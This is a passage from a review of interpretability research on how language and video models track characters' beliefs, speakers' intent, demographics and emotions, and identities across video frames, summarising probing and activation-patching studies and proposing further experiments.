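So far, neither character knows what the other did. A second version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. The right answer to the question about Bob and the cup is now "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there, and sends another to the words that follow. They tested this by copying activations from a story in which Bob could see into one in which he couldn't. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence made the model answer as if Bob knew about the coffee, but only between layers 10 and 23. Replacing those at the question and answer positions worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement was enough alone, but making both worked from layer 10 onwards. This is the expected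 result if the model uses a lookback, because the pointer and the address have to match, and changing only one of them breaks the match.

They are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the observed character's ordering ID, because the effect weakened when they blocked attention from the visibility sentence to the earlier sentence about that character. If so, the model answers the question about Bob by using Carla's label, rather than by copying the coffee into a record of Bob's beliefs.

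The mechanism has limits even in these short stories. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, the models answered well when no character could see another, but none of the three models tested did so consistently when some characters could see others. Smaller models often failed the two-character task too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 35% of the time without visibility and 8.5% with it, compared with 95% and 92% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

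### A character as a label

The model does not need anything special about belief for most of this. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, had already found similar labels in models that read where Alice and Bob live. They proposed that the activations for an attribute, such as a country, are roughly a sum:

activations = vector for the attribute + vector for its label

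A person and the country they live in get matching labels. To test whether the model adds these labels to its representations of people and countries, researchers exchanged the label vectors of two countries without changing the countries themselves. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second, as expected if the model now placed each person in the other's country. When the researchers exchanged the people's labels as well, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

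Longer lists complicate this account. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and what they love. Labels for position in the list worked well near the beginning and end but became blurred in the middle, where they accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour. There the models relied more on two other mechanisms, one that finds the answer through the word in the question ("Ann" in "what goes with Ann?") and one that uses a pointer to the answer word itself. A formula combining all three matched the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. In a story with many characters, a model probably relies partly on a character's name to look up the kind of information it finds through "first" and "second" in Bob and Carla's story.

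A model can answer questions about Bob's beliefs without storing those beliefs together. In the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found, the model stores what Bob knows about the bottle at the word "beer" and what he can see at the visibility sentence. It combines the two when someone asks about his beliefs. The model represents Bob himself as a label that both records share. The network may also hold a fuller summary of Bob elsewhere, but the model's answers about these stories don't seem to depend on one.

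An ordering ID is closer to an identity than the label "mine" in Othello-GPT, since Bob keeps his ID when Carla acts. But each character in these stories acts only once, so "the first character" is also "whoever acts in the first sentence". A story in which Bob acts, then Carla, then Bob again would distinguish between the two. If the model labeled Bob's second drink "first character", the label would depend on the character rather than the position of the sentence.

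The mechanism may not be very general. Prakash and colleagues found a similar sequence of steps in the same model on BigToM, though they could repeat only some of their tests. The labels were in largely different subspaces, so a tool that reads them in one set of stories would probably fail in the other. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, this counts against treating either subspace as the model's general way of representing beliefs.

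### When the belief is wrong

No character in the stories about Bob and Carla has a false belief. Each container gets one drink, which never changes, so a character is either right about the contents or doesn't know them. Two studies from 2026 examine what happens when a belief conflicts with reality.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained a small subspace to control the model's answer about Anna's belief. When they replaced the contents of that subspace with those from another text, the model answered with the other text's colour. The same subspace controlled the answer about the real colour, with 87–95% of its full effect across three families of models. The model therefore seems to store "blue" in the same way whether it is a belief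 or a fact.

The difference appeared at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took a small component from a text about somebody's belief, which involved a different object and colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then always answered with the believed colour from the text accompanying the question, rather than the colour from the other text. A separate component did the reverse. Steele and colleagues call these components *routers*. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

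A probe would have been misleading here. A linear probe at the colour word could identify with 100% accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality, presumably because the model had just processed "believes" or "in reality". But that information was not in the subspace that controlled the answers.

The model represented inferred beliefs in a similar place to stated ones. When the text gave only which of two painters a character had watched, swapping the painter changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. A subspace trained on inferred beliefs also steered stated beliefs, and vice versa.

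The texts are very short and come from a few templates. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered both kinds of question accurately enough in only one of five samples, while the 14-billion-parameter version did so in all five. In the models tested, the ability to infer beliefs appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper cites *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 open-weight models, for a similar trend with size.

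### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In the second study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested whether any of these mechanisms are specific to reasoning about minds. They compared three kinds of outdated record, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models Prakash and colleagues used.

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. The third version is Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, changing the list `a` leaves `b` unchanged, but after `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

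Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head with its output on a matching prompt and measured how the answer changed. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, affected whether the model gave the outdated value or the current one. Another group, in layers 36 to 46, affected which particular answer it retrieved. When a pair of prompts differed in both respects, the effects were close to the sum of the separate effects (correlation 0.98).

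The heads that responded to outdated records were largely the same in all three versions. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Steering vectors also transferred. On questions about Alice, a vector made from belief stories shifted the score of the outdated answer relative to the current one by 20.9, while a vector made from photograph stories shifted it by 23.2 and one made from code by 15.6.

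Transfer in the other directions was weaker. On photograph questions, the belief vector had 68% of the photograph vector's effect, and the code vector had 23%. On code questions, the belief and photograph vectors had less than 40% of the code vector's effect. Some of this difference is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen these heads for their effect on belief questions, but it suggests that the three tasks share only some of their mechanisms.

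In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first, so the heads might simply signal "first location". The code examples separate being outdated from coming first, and there the heads' activations matched the distinction between copied and shared lists much better than the position of the answer.

These results make it harder to call the mechanism a theory of mind, at least in these tasks, because the same mechanism handles both Alice's outdated belief and an outdated photograph. Human brains may differ, since one region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs and maps, though researchers dispute how to interpret this. Sahin and colleagues found circuits that are not specific to beliefs, but they note that they have not ruled out others that are.

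Their findings fit the lookback account. The signal for an outdated record could determine whether the model fetches the old value or the new one, while the ordering IDs determine where it finds that value. Both would operate when the question arrives, so the model would have to work out at that point what each character had seen. This should be difficult in long stories with many entrances, exits and conversations. Sahin and colleagues cite a test built by searching for such stories, in which accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Those are older models, and the failures don't show which step went wrong.

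### Whose false belief

Neither of these studies tested two characters with different false beliefs about the same thing. Sahin and colleagues list this among the experiments still to do, because a signal that means "use the outdated value" is enough only when there is one outdated value. If a cup was really red, but Anna thought it was blue and Ben thought it was green, that signal could not distinguish Anna's belief from Ben's.

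Steele's routers would be a good way to test this. An experimenter could take the router from a question about Anna's belief and insert it into a question about Ben's. If the answer changed from green to blue, the router would carry information about whose belief to use. If the answer stayed green, the router would represent only "somebody's belief", and the model would have to identify the believer in some other way, perhaps with the ordering IDs. In a preliminary result on a related case, Steele and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model used a different router for "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" than for a simple belief. That router could represent the pair of people or just a belief about a belief.

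## What speakers mean, feel and are

A narrator can state what Anna believes, but in a conversation readers have to infer what people think and feel from their words, and a model that predicts the next message has only the same words. When somebody says "It's cold in here", the literal content is a claim about the temperature. The *communicative intent*, or what the speaker wants to achieve by saying it, is probably to have somebody close the window. This distinction comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom a cooperative listener answers what the speaker meant. The remark is also slight evidence of how the speaker feels and of what kind of person is speaking, perhaps someone old or unwell. An intent may last for one message and a mood for a whole conversation, while age and education are more lasting traits, like a chess player's skill.

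### Wanting praise or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for intent in messages from people sharing something they made. Some want recognition and others want criticism. One sender writes, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." Another writes, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both end with the same words, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

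Kwon wrote 120 such messages about 60 objects, with eight wordings for each intent. Kwon then trained a linear probe on the activations just before the model's reply, using seven pairs of wordings, and tested it on the eighth. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe's accuracy was 100% at the best layer, compared with 48% for a classifier that only counted words. The probe also reached 100% on five other models. It reached 99% on two models not yet trained as assistants, so training on next-word prediction seems to be enough.

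The identical endings stop the probe from getting the intent from the last few words alone, but this control is limited because attention can carry information forward from earlier words. Testing on unseen wordings is a more important control, but the word-count baseline is weak there because it treats "blunt" and "critical" as unrelated. A stricter baseline would use the meanings of the words without the rest of the model's processing. The probe was already right 74% of the time at layer 6 of 36, and word meanings may account for some of that.

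Only the messages that invited criticism contained a request, so the probe could have been detecting requests. Kwon tested this with messages in which both kinds of sender ask for something, such as "please just celebrate this with me". The probe still scored 90–100% on four models, compared with 69% for a baseline using word counts.

In all of these messages, the sender says what kind of response they want, but in Kwon's harder test the sender only implies it. One sender mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, and another that it is going in a portfolio, which suggests they want scrutiny. Probes identified the implied intent 87–95% of the time across the six models, compared with 65% for word counts.

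Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so Kwon wrote more messages that varied warmth and intent separately. A probe trained to detect intent only on warm messages classified neutral ones with 83% accuracy on the Qwen model but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on neutral messages and tested on warm ones were 75–80% accurate. A probe that detected only warmth would have scored about 50%, because all its training messages were equally warm, so warmth can't be the whole explanation. But probes scored 100% when Kwon trained and tested them at the same level of warmth, so the Llama probe trained on warm messages lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing when tested on neutral ones. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to the warm messages.

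Results were similar for a second implied contrast, whether someone describing a difficulty wanted sympathy or a solution. Probes identified this correctly 71–86% of the time, compared with 57% for word counts.

None of these messages came from a real sender. Kwon decided that sharing a portfolio calls for criticism, although some people share theirs to be admired. The probes therefore show that the models' activations separate situations roughly as Kwon would, and probably as most readers would. A better test would use messages from people who had privately recorded what they wanted.

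### Does the intent affect the reply?

Kwon counts a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it doesn't offer unrequested feedback. Qwen2.5-3B's replies met this standard only 65% of the time, even though a probe could decode the intent perfectly. Steering the model towards "wants recognition" at layer 30 raised the figure to 98%. An explicit instruction in the prompt raised it to 93%, while a vague one, to "consider what this person is looking for", lowered it to 45%.

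Two of the other models improved similarly, from 60% to 95% and from 57% to 85%. The remaining three already followed the wish 82–93% of the time, so they had little room to improve.

In the small Qwen model, steering had almost no effect at layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, and worked only from about layer 28. Kwon takes this as a sign that the model represents the intent before using it, but concedes that many features show the same order. Steering may work at later layers here than it did for subgoals in the grid world because deciding whether to offer feedback needs fewer further layers than turning a subgoal into a step.

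It is less clear whether the steering changes the represented intent or just suppresses feedback. When Kwon applied the same direction to messages from people who had asked for criticism, the share of replies that gave any fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% on the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. Both explanations predict such a fall. Kwon argues against mere suppression by pointing out that the steering direction is nearly at right angles to the direction that best separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is only moderate evidence, because the second direction is a noisy estimate and later layers could turn a change along almost any direction into less feedback.

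The intent direction also had only slightly more effect than the strongest random directions. Kwon steered 24 conversations each way and counted how many more replies contained feedback when steered towards criticism. On the smallest Qwen model, the difference was 14 for the intent direction and 13 for the most extreme of 48 random directions. On the next larger model, the figures were 16 and 15. For sympathy versus solutions, some random directions had more effect than the learned one, and Kwon reports that experiment as a failure.

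Having the model write the sender's next message could separate the two explanations. A sender who hoped for praise but got a list of flaws should sound hurt, while one who wanted to hear the flaws should sound grateful. If steering changed the predicted reaction to the same reply, it would have changed something about how the model represents the sender, rather than only suppressing feedback.

### Age, gender, education and class

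Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed Llama-2-Chat-13B for more lasting facts about the person talking to it. They generated 13,900 conversations with labelled users by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or social class, with instructions to make the conversation reflect that attribute.

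The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the model's activations to predict user attributes such as age. For the *reading probes*, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and used the activations at the end of that sentence. These probes were right 94–98% of the time, depending on the attribute. The *control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's own message and were right 91–96% of the time.

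Garg's audit of published probes compared these scores with those of a classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations. The classifier scored 92–98%. Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the classifier, and every control probe scored below it. The user's side of the conversation alone was enough to reach 91–98%.

When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 90% for class and 76% for gender. The classifier had therefore learned, in part, how GPT-3.5 imitates different kinds of people, so some of the evidence was about GPT-3.5's style rather than about users. Probe accuracy that rises through the layers only as far as the floor is not evidence of anything beyond the text, although Chen and colleagues took the rise as a sign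 that the probes were picking up more than the raw text.

The audit leaves open whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user. The role-played users' wording reveals their attributes, so a probe would score about as well on a network that only retained the wording as on one that had inferred who the user was. Testing for a user model would require conversations in which the attribute affects what comes next but is hard to detect from the wording.

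Chen and colleagues' interventions are more informative. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and steered the model once towards each of two opposite values. GPT-4 then judged which answer belonged to which kind of user. It was correct for 93–100% of questions when the model was steered with the control probes and 80–93% with the reading probes. The reading probes were therefore worse at changing the attributes, although they were slightly better at reading them. In one conversation, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but said that no direct flights existed after it was steered towards low social class.

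The directions affect the answers, but they might not represent the user. One of the questions was "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" Steering towards "female" could make the model suggest women's hairstyles no matter who was asking. An easy check would be to ask how the user's brother should style his hair. If the model still suggested women's styles, the direction would represent a topic of conversation rather than the user.

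*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced part of such an inference through individual neurons. When a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and the model has to fill in the user's gender in an information box, it answers "Male". The paper calls this data relatively contrived. The result shows that a model can stereotype a user when the prompt requires a gender, but not whether it does so in an ordinary chat. Chen and colleagues' reading probes have the same limitation, since the added sentence prompts the model for the attribute.

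### Real users and their topics

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested linear probes on real conversations from two collections whose participants had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes. The probes did poorly. On Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, they usually beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but the best F1 scores were only around 0.4 with all groups included and 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups. The researchers also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes directly, and it did better than always naming the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

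These scores may be low because the models don't track who their users are, or because a single conversation reveals too little for anyone to tell. Most participants in the larger collection started from a prepared opening question, which reveals little about them. In Chen and colleagues' data, the baseline score was already close to the highest achievable score. In the real conversations, the highest achievable score may itself be low, and nobody knows how low.

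Neplenbroek and colleagues then added questions to the end of each conversation, including what salary the user should ask for in a new job. Average recommendations for different groups differed by at most $571, but recommendations for individual conversations differed by as much as $20,000. The conversation's topic was generally the best predictor of the recommendation. Users got higher figures after discussing luxury travel and lower ones after discussing a job search. The next table gives the average difference between two users' salary recommendations from Gemma.

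| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A change of topic made a difference of more than $170, and a change of group made a difference of $14 at most.

However, topics vary between groups, so a chatbot can treat young and old users differently without inferring anyone's age. Younger participants talked more about looking for work, so they got slightly lower recommendations on average. When the researchers included topics in their statistical model, the influence of the demographic features fell by about 14%, so topics account for some of the group differences but apparently not most of them.

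### Two people in one dialogue

In a dialogue, a model may have to distinguish one speaker's inferred intent or age from the other's. In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3 models for the mental states of both parties in negotiations over food, water and firewood. On the 8-billion-parameter model, linear probes got at most 28% of one negotiator's states exactly right, and at most 4% when both negotiators were scored together.

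A trained decoder did much better. This second language model receives the first model's activations for the whole dialogue and answers questions about them. It was right about one negotiator 62% of the time, the other 70% and both 46%. If its errors about the two were independent, it would be right about both 43% of the time (0.62 × 0.70). The decoder therefore probably didn't swap the negotiators very often, because a swap would make both answers wrong at once.

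But if the activations preserve the dialogue, a decoder of this size could infer from it what each party wants. *CoSToM* (2026) has the same problem, because it feeds a model's activations into a second copy of the model to find beliefs, desires and intentions.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

The most detailed evidence about how a model separates two speakers concerns their emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions that vary a lot in neutral text. This produced an *emotion vector* for each word, such as "desperate" or "calm". Sofroniew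 and colleagues stress that these vectors represent concepts of emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything.

The vectors affect behaviour. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each one on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

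To find out whose emotion a vector represents, researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. They could then compute vectors for either speaker's emotion during either speaker's turn.

| Whose turn it is | Whose emotion | Kind of vector |
|---|---|---|
| human | human | present speaker |
| assistant | assistant | present speaker |
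| human | assistant | other speaker |
| assistant | human | other speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Both kinds of vector had much the same arrangement of emotions, with "sad" near "grief" and far from "joy". The model seems to represent this arrangement twice, along different directions, once for the present speaker and once for the other speaker. The speakers swap these roles every turn, as "mine" and "yours" swap in Othello-GPT.

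As a result, no fixed linear probe on these directions can track one person's emotion through a conversation. Let h be how angry the human is and a how angry the assistant is. On the human's turn, the present-speaker direction gives h and the other-speaker direction gives a. On the assistant's turn, the values are swapped. A probe with weights u and v therefore computes u·h + v·a on the human's turn and u·a + v·h on the assistant's. To get h on both turns, the probe would need u = 1 and v = 0 on the human's turn and u = 0 and v = 1 on the assistant's, so it would also need the current speaker as an input.

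Sofroniew and colleagues renamed the speakers Person 1 and Person 2 to check whether the roles depend on the labels "Human" and "Assistant". The vectors were almost the same. They also found no sign of a special representation for the assistant's own emotions. The vectors from the stories, which have no such speakers, resembled the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones.

"The present speaker's emotion" is only an approximate description. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking a large dose of Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in late layers while the model was still processing the user's cheerful message. The user isn't frightened, so this activity reflects the danger of the situation. The other-speaker vectors also seem to be mixed, partly representing how the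 present speaker might react to the other's emotion.

The vectors are better understood as representing the emotion that matters for the next few words. Their activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, correlated at 0.87 with their activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message.

### Whether an emotion stays with a person

The model must still connect emotions to individuals, or it would lose track of who is upset. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 16 texts in which two people have different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both again. When the text returned to a person, for instance with the word "her", the representation of that person's emotion was weak in early layers and grew stronger in later ones, while that of the other person's emotion stayed weak. The model apparently retrieves a person's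 emotion when the text mentions them again, much as it retrieves Bob's drink in the lookback mechanism.

They also looked for a record that stays active for as long as the person has the emotion. They generated dialogues in which an introduction described a character's emotion and the character then expressed it, hid it or discussed a neutral topic. They used a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had from the character's turns. It was right 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic and 71–83% in the other conditions, compared with 7% for guessing.

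Sofroniew and colleagues rejected these figures as evidence of a lasting record. On ordinary documents the probe's directions were barely active, and the passages that activated them most had little to do with emotion. They suspect that the probe had fitted peculiarities of the generated dialogues. They suggest that if the model does keep a lasting record of a character's emotion, it is either nonlinear or implicit in the information that attention can retrieve from earlier positions.

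Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that an emotion belongs to a character only if episodes accumulate into a history, a self-model ties that history to lasting values, and a body gives the system something at stake. Zare concludes from these results that representations any speaker can use in turn don't meet these conditions. Zare also applies Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and finds that accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because there is no fact for an emotion to be correct about. That holds for any emotion of the model's own, but accuracy does apply to the emotions it attributes to speakers, since a model that represents a speaker as calm when the story makes him furious is wrong about him.

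Other studies support only some of these findings. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the story method on Gemma 2 27B before any assistant training, but did not attempt the steering experiments. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that emotions are arranged mainly by how pleasant and how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected this arrangement, and think that a simple model of word meanings might show a similar one. The more surprising finding, that the present speaker's emotions are represented separately from the other speaker's, so far seems to have been shown in only one closed model.

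### What a third speaker would add

In a two-person conversation, the other speaker is at once the only silent person, the last person who spoke and the addressee. With a third participant, different people can fill these roles. Suppose Ben, who is angry, has just spoken, and Ann is now speaking to Cal, who is calm. The emotion that the other-speaker vectors show during Ann's turn would depend on whether they represent everyone who is silent, the last person who spoke or the addressee.

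| What "other speaker" stands for | Expected reading during Ann's turn |
|---|---|
| everyone who is silent | a mixture of angry and calm |
| whoever spoke last | angry |
| whoever Ann is addressing | calm |
| each listener separately | angry for Ben and calm for Cal, in different subspaces |

If Ben and Cal exchanged emotions, a mixture would look the same, but separate records would swap. An experimenter could then change one record from angry to calm during Ann's turn and let the model continue the conversation. If the record is bound to Ben, his next remarks should become calmer and Cal's should stay the same. With two speakers, an edit to "the other speaker" can affect only one person, so it can't test binding in this way.

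The same design would work for intent. Ann might hope for praise when she shares a birdhouse her sister built, while her sister would rather hear about its flaws. Kwon's probe reads a single answer from such a message, and the test would show whether that answer matches Ann's wish or her sister's.

Suitable conversations are hard to find. This test needs emotion labels for the silent participants, but *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (2026) notes that two well-known collections of group conversations, MELD and EmotionLines, focus on the emotion of whoever is speaking. Removing the speakers' names also leaves some clues to who is who. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), a language model given 120 unlabelled transcripts identified the exact number of participants in about 34% of them and came within one in 72%. Researchers could generate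 dialogues with randomly assigned emotions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, but because of the stylistic clues that Garg found, they would have to train their probes on one generator's dialogues and test them on another's.

The hardest test would be a participant who goes silent. Suppose Cal says at the start that he is furious, then neither speaks nor is mentioned for twenty turns. If the model retrieves a speaker's emotion only when it is relevant, Cal's anger should be hard to decode from the activations during those turns and become decodable again when he speaks. Editing the activations at his opening remark should then change what he says later, while editing those in between should make little difference. If the edits in between changed Cal's words and nobody else's, that would be evidence of the lasting record that Sofroniew and colleagues failed to find.

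## Characters in video: following them and reading their aims

Someone who does nothing in a video still takes up part of every frame unless they leave the picture, whereas a speaker who falls silent doesn't appear in a transcript until they speak again. A video model can therefore tie a mood or a goal to a visible body, but it has to match each body from one frame to the next.

Suppose two brothers in identical yellow raincoats cross a square, and one is hurrying to catch a bus. *Following* them means telling them apart from frame to frame, even when their paths cross. *Recognition* means knowing which brother has come out from behind a parked van. *Reading their aims* means representing that this brother wants to catch the bus, or that he believes it hasn't left yet. A model can do one of these without the others. A tracker can follow a ball, which has no aims, and a model might detect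 that someone in the square is hurrying without identifying who.

### Generators, encoders and models that answer questions

Most current video generators are *diffusion models*. During training, a program mixes random noise into real videos:

noisy video = √α × video + √(1 − α) × noise

The closer α is to zero, the more noise there is. The network learns to predict the noise, and it makes a new video by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. It usually works on a compressed version of the video, which a separate network called an autoencoder produces and later turns back into pictures. A standard diffusion model processes all the frames of a clip together, so it doesn't strictly predict the next one. *World models* of games come closer, because they generate new frames from earlier ones and the players' button presses.

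A *predictive encoder* such as V-JEPA learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. A *video-language model* turns frames into vectors, places them in one sequence with the words of a question, and passes the sequence to a language model that writes an answer.

Researchers probe each type of model differently. For a diffusion model, they can add noise to a real clip, run the network once and save its activations, so they have to choose a noise level as well as a layer. For an encoder, they run the clip through the network and either train a probe on the activations or measure the distance between the activations for different clips. For a video-language model, they usually read the activations at the last word, as they do for models that read stories.

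### Following two identical balls

In *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made 30 animated clips of two identical balls moving independently. They labelled each ball in the first frame, then tracked it using the activations of I2VGen-XL, a video generator that had not been trained to track anything. They assigned each pixel's label based on the nearby pixels in earlier frames with the most similar activations.

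The labelled regions overlapped with the true ones by 87.2% on average. Most of the 14 other methods tested on these clips scored around 50%, which is what a tracker would get by picking one of the two balls at random. The best scored 64.7%. On real videos of similar-looking animals and objects, Zhang and colleagues combined the generator's activations with those of an image model. This method scored 66.0 on a measure that combines region overlap and outline accuracy, compared with 60.7 for the best alternative.

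Tracking the balls worked best at a very high noise level, which left almost nothing of their appearance. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that when noise has destroyed the detail in every frame, the network can only reconstruct coarse features of the clip, such as how objects change position. When there is little noise, it mostly has surfaces and edges left to reconstruct. The noise also differs from frame to frame while a ball's path is continuous, so a network that combines frames can presumably recover the path even when no single frame shows the ball clearly.

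The comparison favors the generator, though, because the other methods process each frame separately. They have no access to motion and can tell two identical balls apart only by position. None of the methods is a video network with untrained weights, which would show how much of the advantage comes from just combining frames. A simple baseline could also give each ball the label of whichever ball was closest to that spot in the previous frame. If the balls move only a little between frames and rarely touch, this rule would almost always be right.

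The generator also doesn't keep track of the balls by itself. It accepts at most 16 frames, so the researchers cut longer videos into overlapping windows, and their tracking program carried the labels from one window to the next. The activations provide the evidence that a ball is the same one as a moment ago, but the program records which ball is which, much as Hanna's program kept track of which chess player was to move.

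### Giving a character the same face twice

A video generator prompted twice for a grey-haired general may well produce two different generals. *BachVid* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixes this without further training by reusing attention keys and values. Values are the vectors that one position passes to another when its key matches the other's query.

The method first generates an *identity video* and saves its keys and values from 15 layers. While generating the second video, it finds the general by checking which positions attend more to the words that describe him than to the words that describe the room. It matches each of these positions to the most similar one in the identity video, then adds the saved keys and values from the matched positions to those of the new video. The general's cheek in the new video, for example, can then be generated using information from his cheek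 in the first.

Matching the general across videos improved as the generator removed noise, then got worse in the last steps. The identical balls, by contrast, were easiest to follow under heavy noise, because only their paths distinguish them and those paths remain visible through it. The general follows different paths in the two videos, so matching depends on his appearance, which becomes clear only after some noise is removed.

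The method suggests that the generator stores a character's looks across many positions and layers rather than in one compact description. But Yan and colleagues carry the background over in almost the same way, so this mechanism is not specific to characters. Here too, a program outside the generator makes the second general the same man as the first.

### When a player comes back

Recognition after an absence is harder because the model has to keep track of someone it can't currently see. *OverSeer* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with world models that generate what two Minecraft players see, given their first views and all their actions. The players start within sight of each other, separate and meet again. A language model, Claude Opus 5, checks whether another player is visible in each player's view at four moments. An episode counts as correct only if all eight answers are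 right.

In a third task, the players leave while something is happening, such as a creeper (a Minecraft monster) about to explode, and the scene has to show the right outcome when they return. The table gives the percentage of correct episodes for OverSeer and two earlier models, Solaris and γ-World.

| Model | Players meet where they started | Players meet somewhere new | Event seen on return |
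|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris | 0.0 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| γ-World | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| OverSeer without extra cameras | 25.0 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| OverSeer | 60.2 | 37.9 | 40.5 |

The extra cameras are six fixed viewpoints that OverSeer generates alongside the players' own views. When it runs, it receives only the cameras' positions, not pictures from them. Everything in a player's view changes when that player turns around, but in a fixed view only moving things change. OverSeer works with 48 frames at a time, or 2.4 seconds of a 12-second clip. If one player loses sight of their partner for longer than that, the partner no longer appears in the available frames from that player's view, but may still appear in those from a fixed camera.

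OverSeer did better than the earlier models even without the cameras, so the cameras don't account for the whole improvement. The cameras mattered more in the game Doom, where accuracy on the two reunion tasks was 62% and 67% with them, and 12% and 0% without.

The test is strict because a model passes an episode only if all eight answers are right. A model that got each answer right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 61% of episodes. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the partner never reappeared. Realistic images don't guarantee a high score either. When the players met where they had started, Solaris came fairly close to OverSeer on a standard measure of image realism (17.1 against 14.0, where lower is better) but got no episodes right.

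However, the judge is asked only whether another player is visible, and with two players that can only be one person. The reunion tasks therefore measure whether the model puts a player in the right place at the right time. The model receives both players' actions throughout, so it could in principle work out their positions by adding up their steps. A test of recognition would need at least three players. Two could walk off in opposite directions in different outfits, and the judge could be asked which one came back. If they wore the same outfit, only their routes would show which one it was.

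Another experiment shows how such a model might separate characters from their surroundings. To save computation, OverSeer stores each fixed camera's view as one reference picture plus a compact code for what has changed since. When Li, Ng and colleagues combined one clip's code with another clip's reference picture, the moving figure from the first clip appeared in the scene from the second. They had partly designed the model to do this, by adding a training term that pushes the code towards regions that change. The code covers everything that moves in the camera's view, so two players who appear together would share one code.

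### Actions without an owner

A model can put every player in the right place and still be wrong about who did what. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) built a world model of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. The model was trained on 10,000 hours of matches between bots and generates the views of four players from their button presses. They point out that such a model can credit a change to the wrong player, ignore one player's actions or mix up the effects of what several players do.

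Most of the failures they describe are of other kinds. In about forty minutes of human play, the player's car boosted around 80 times and jumped around 30 times when nobody had pressed the button. The clearest cases came at kickoff. The bots open almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and the model made the player's car do the same even when the player held back. A ball that nobody had touched for a while also tended to speed up and roll towards a goal, as if someone had hit it.

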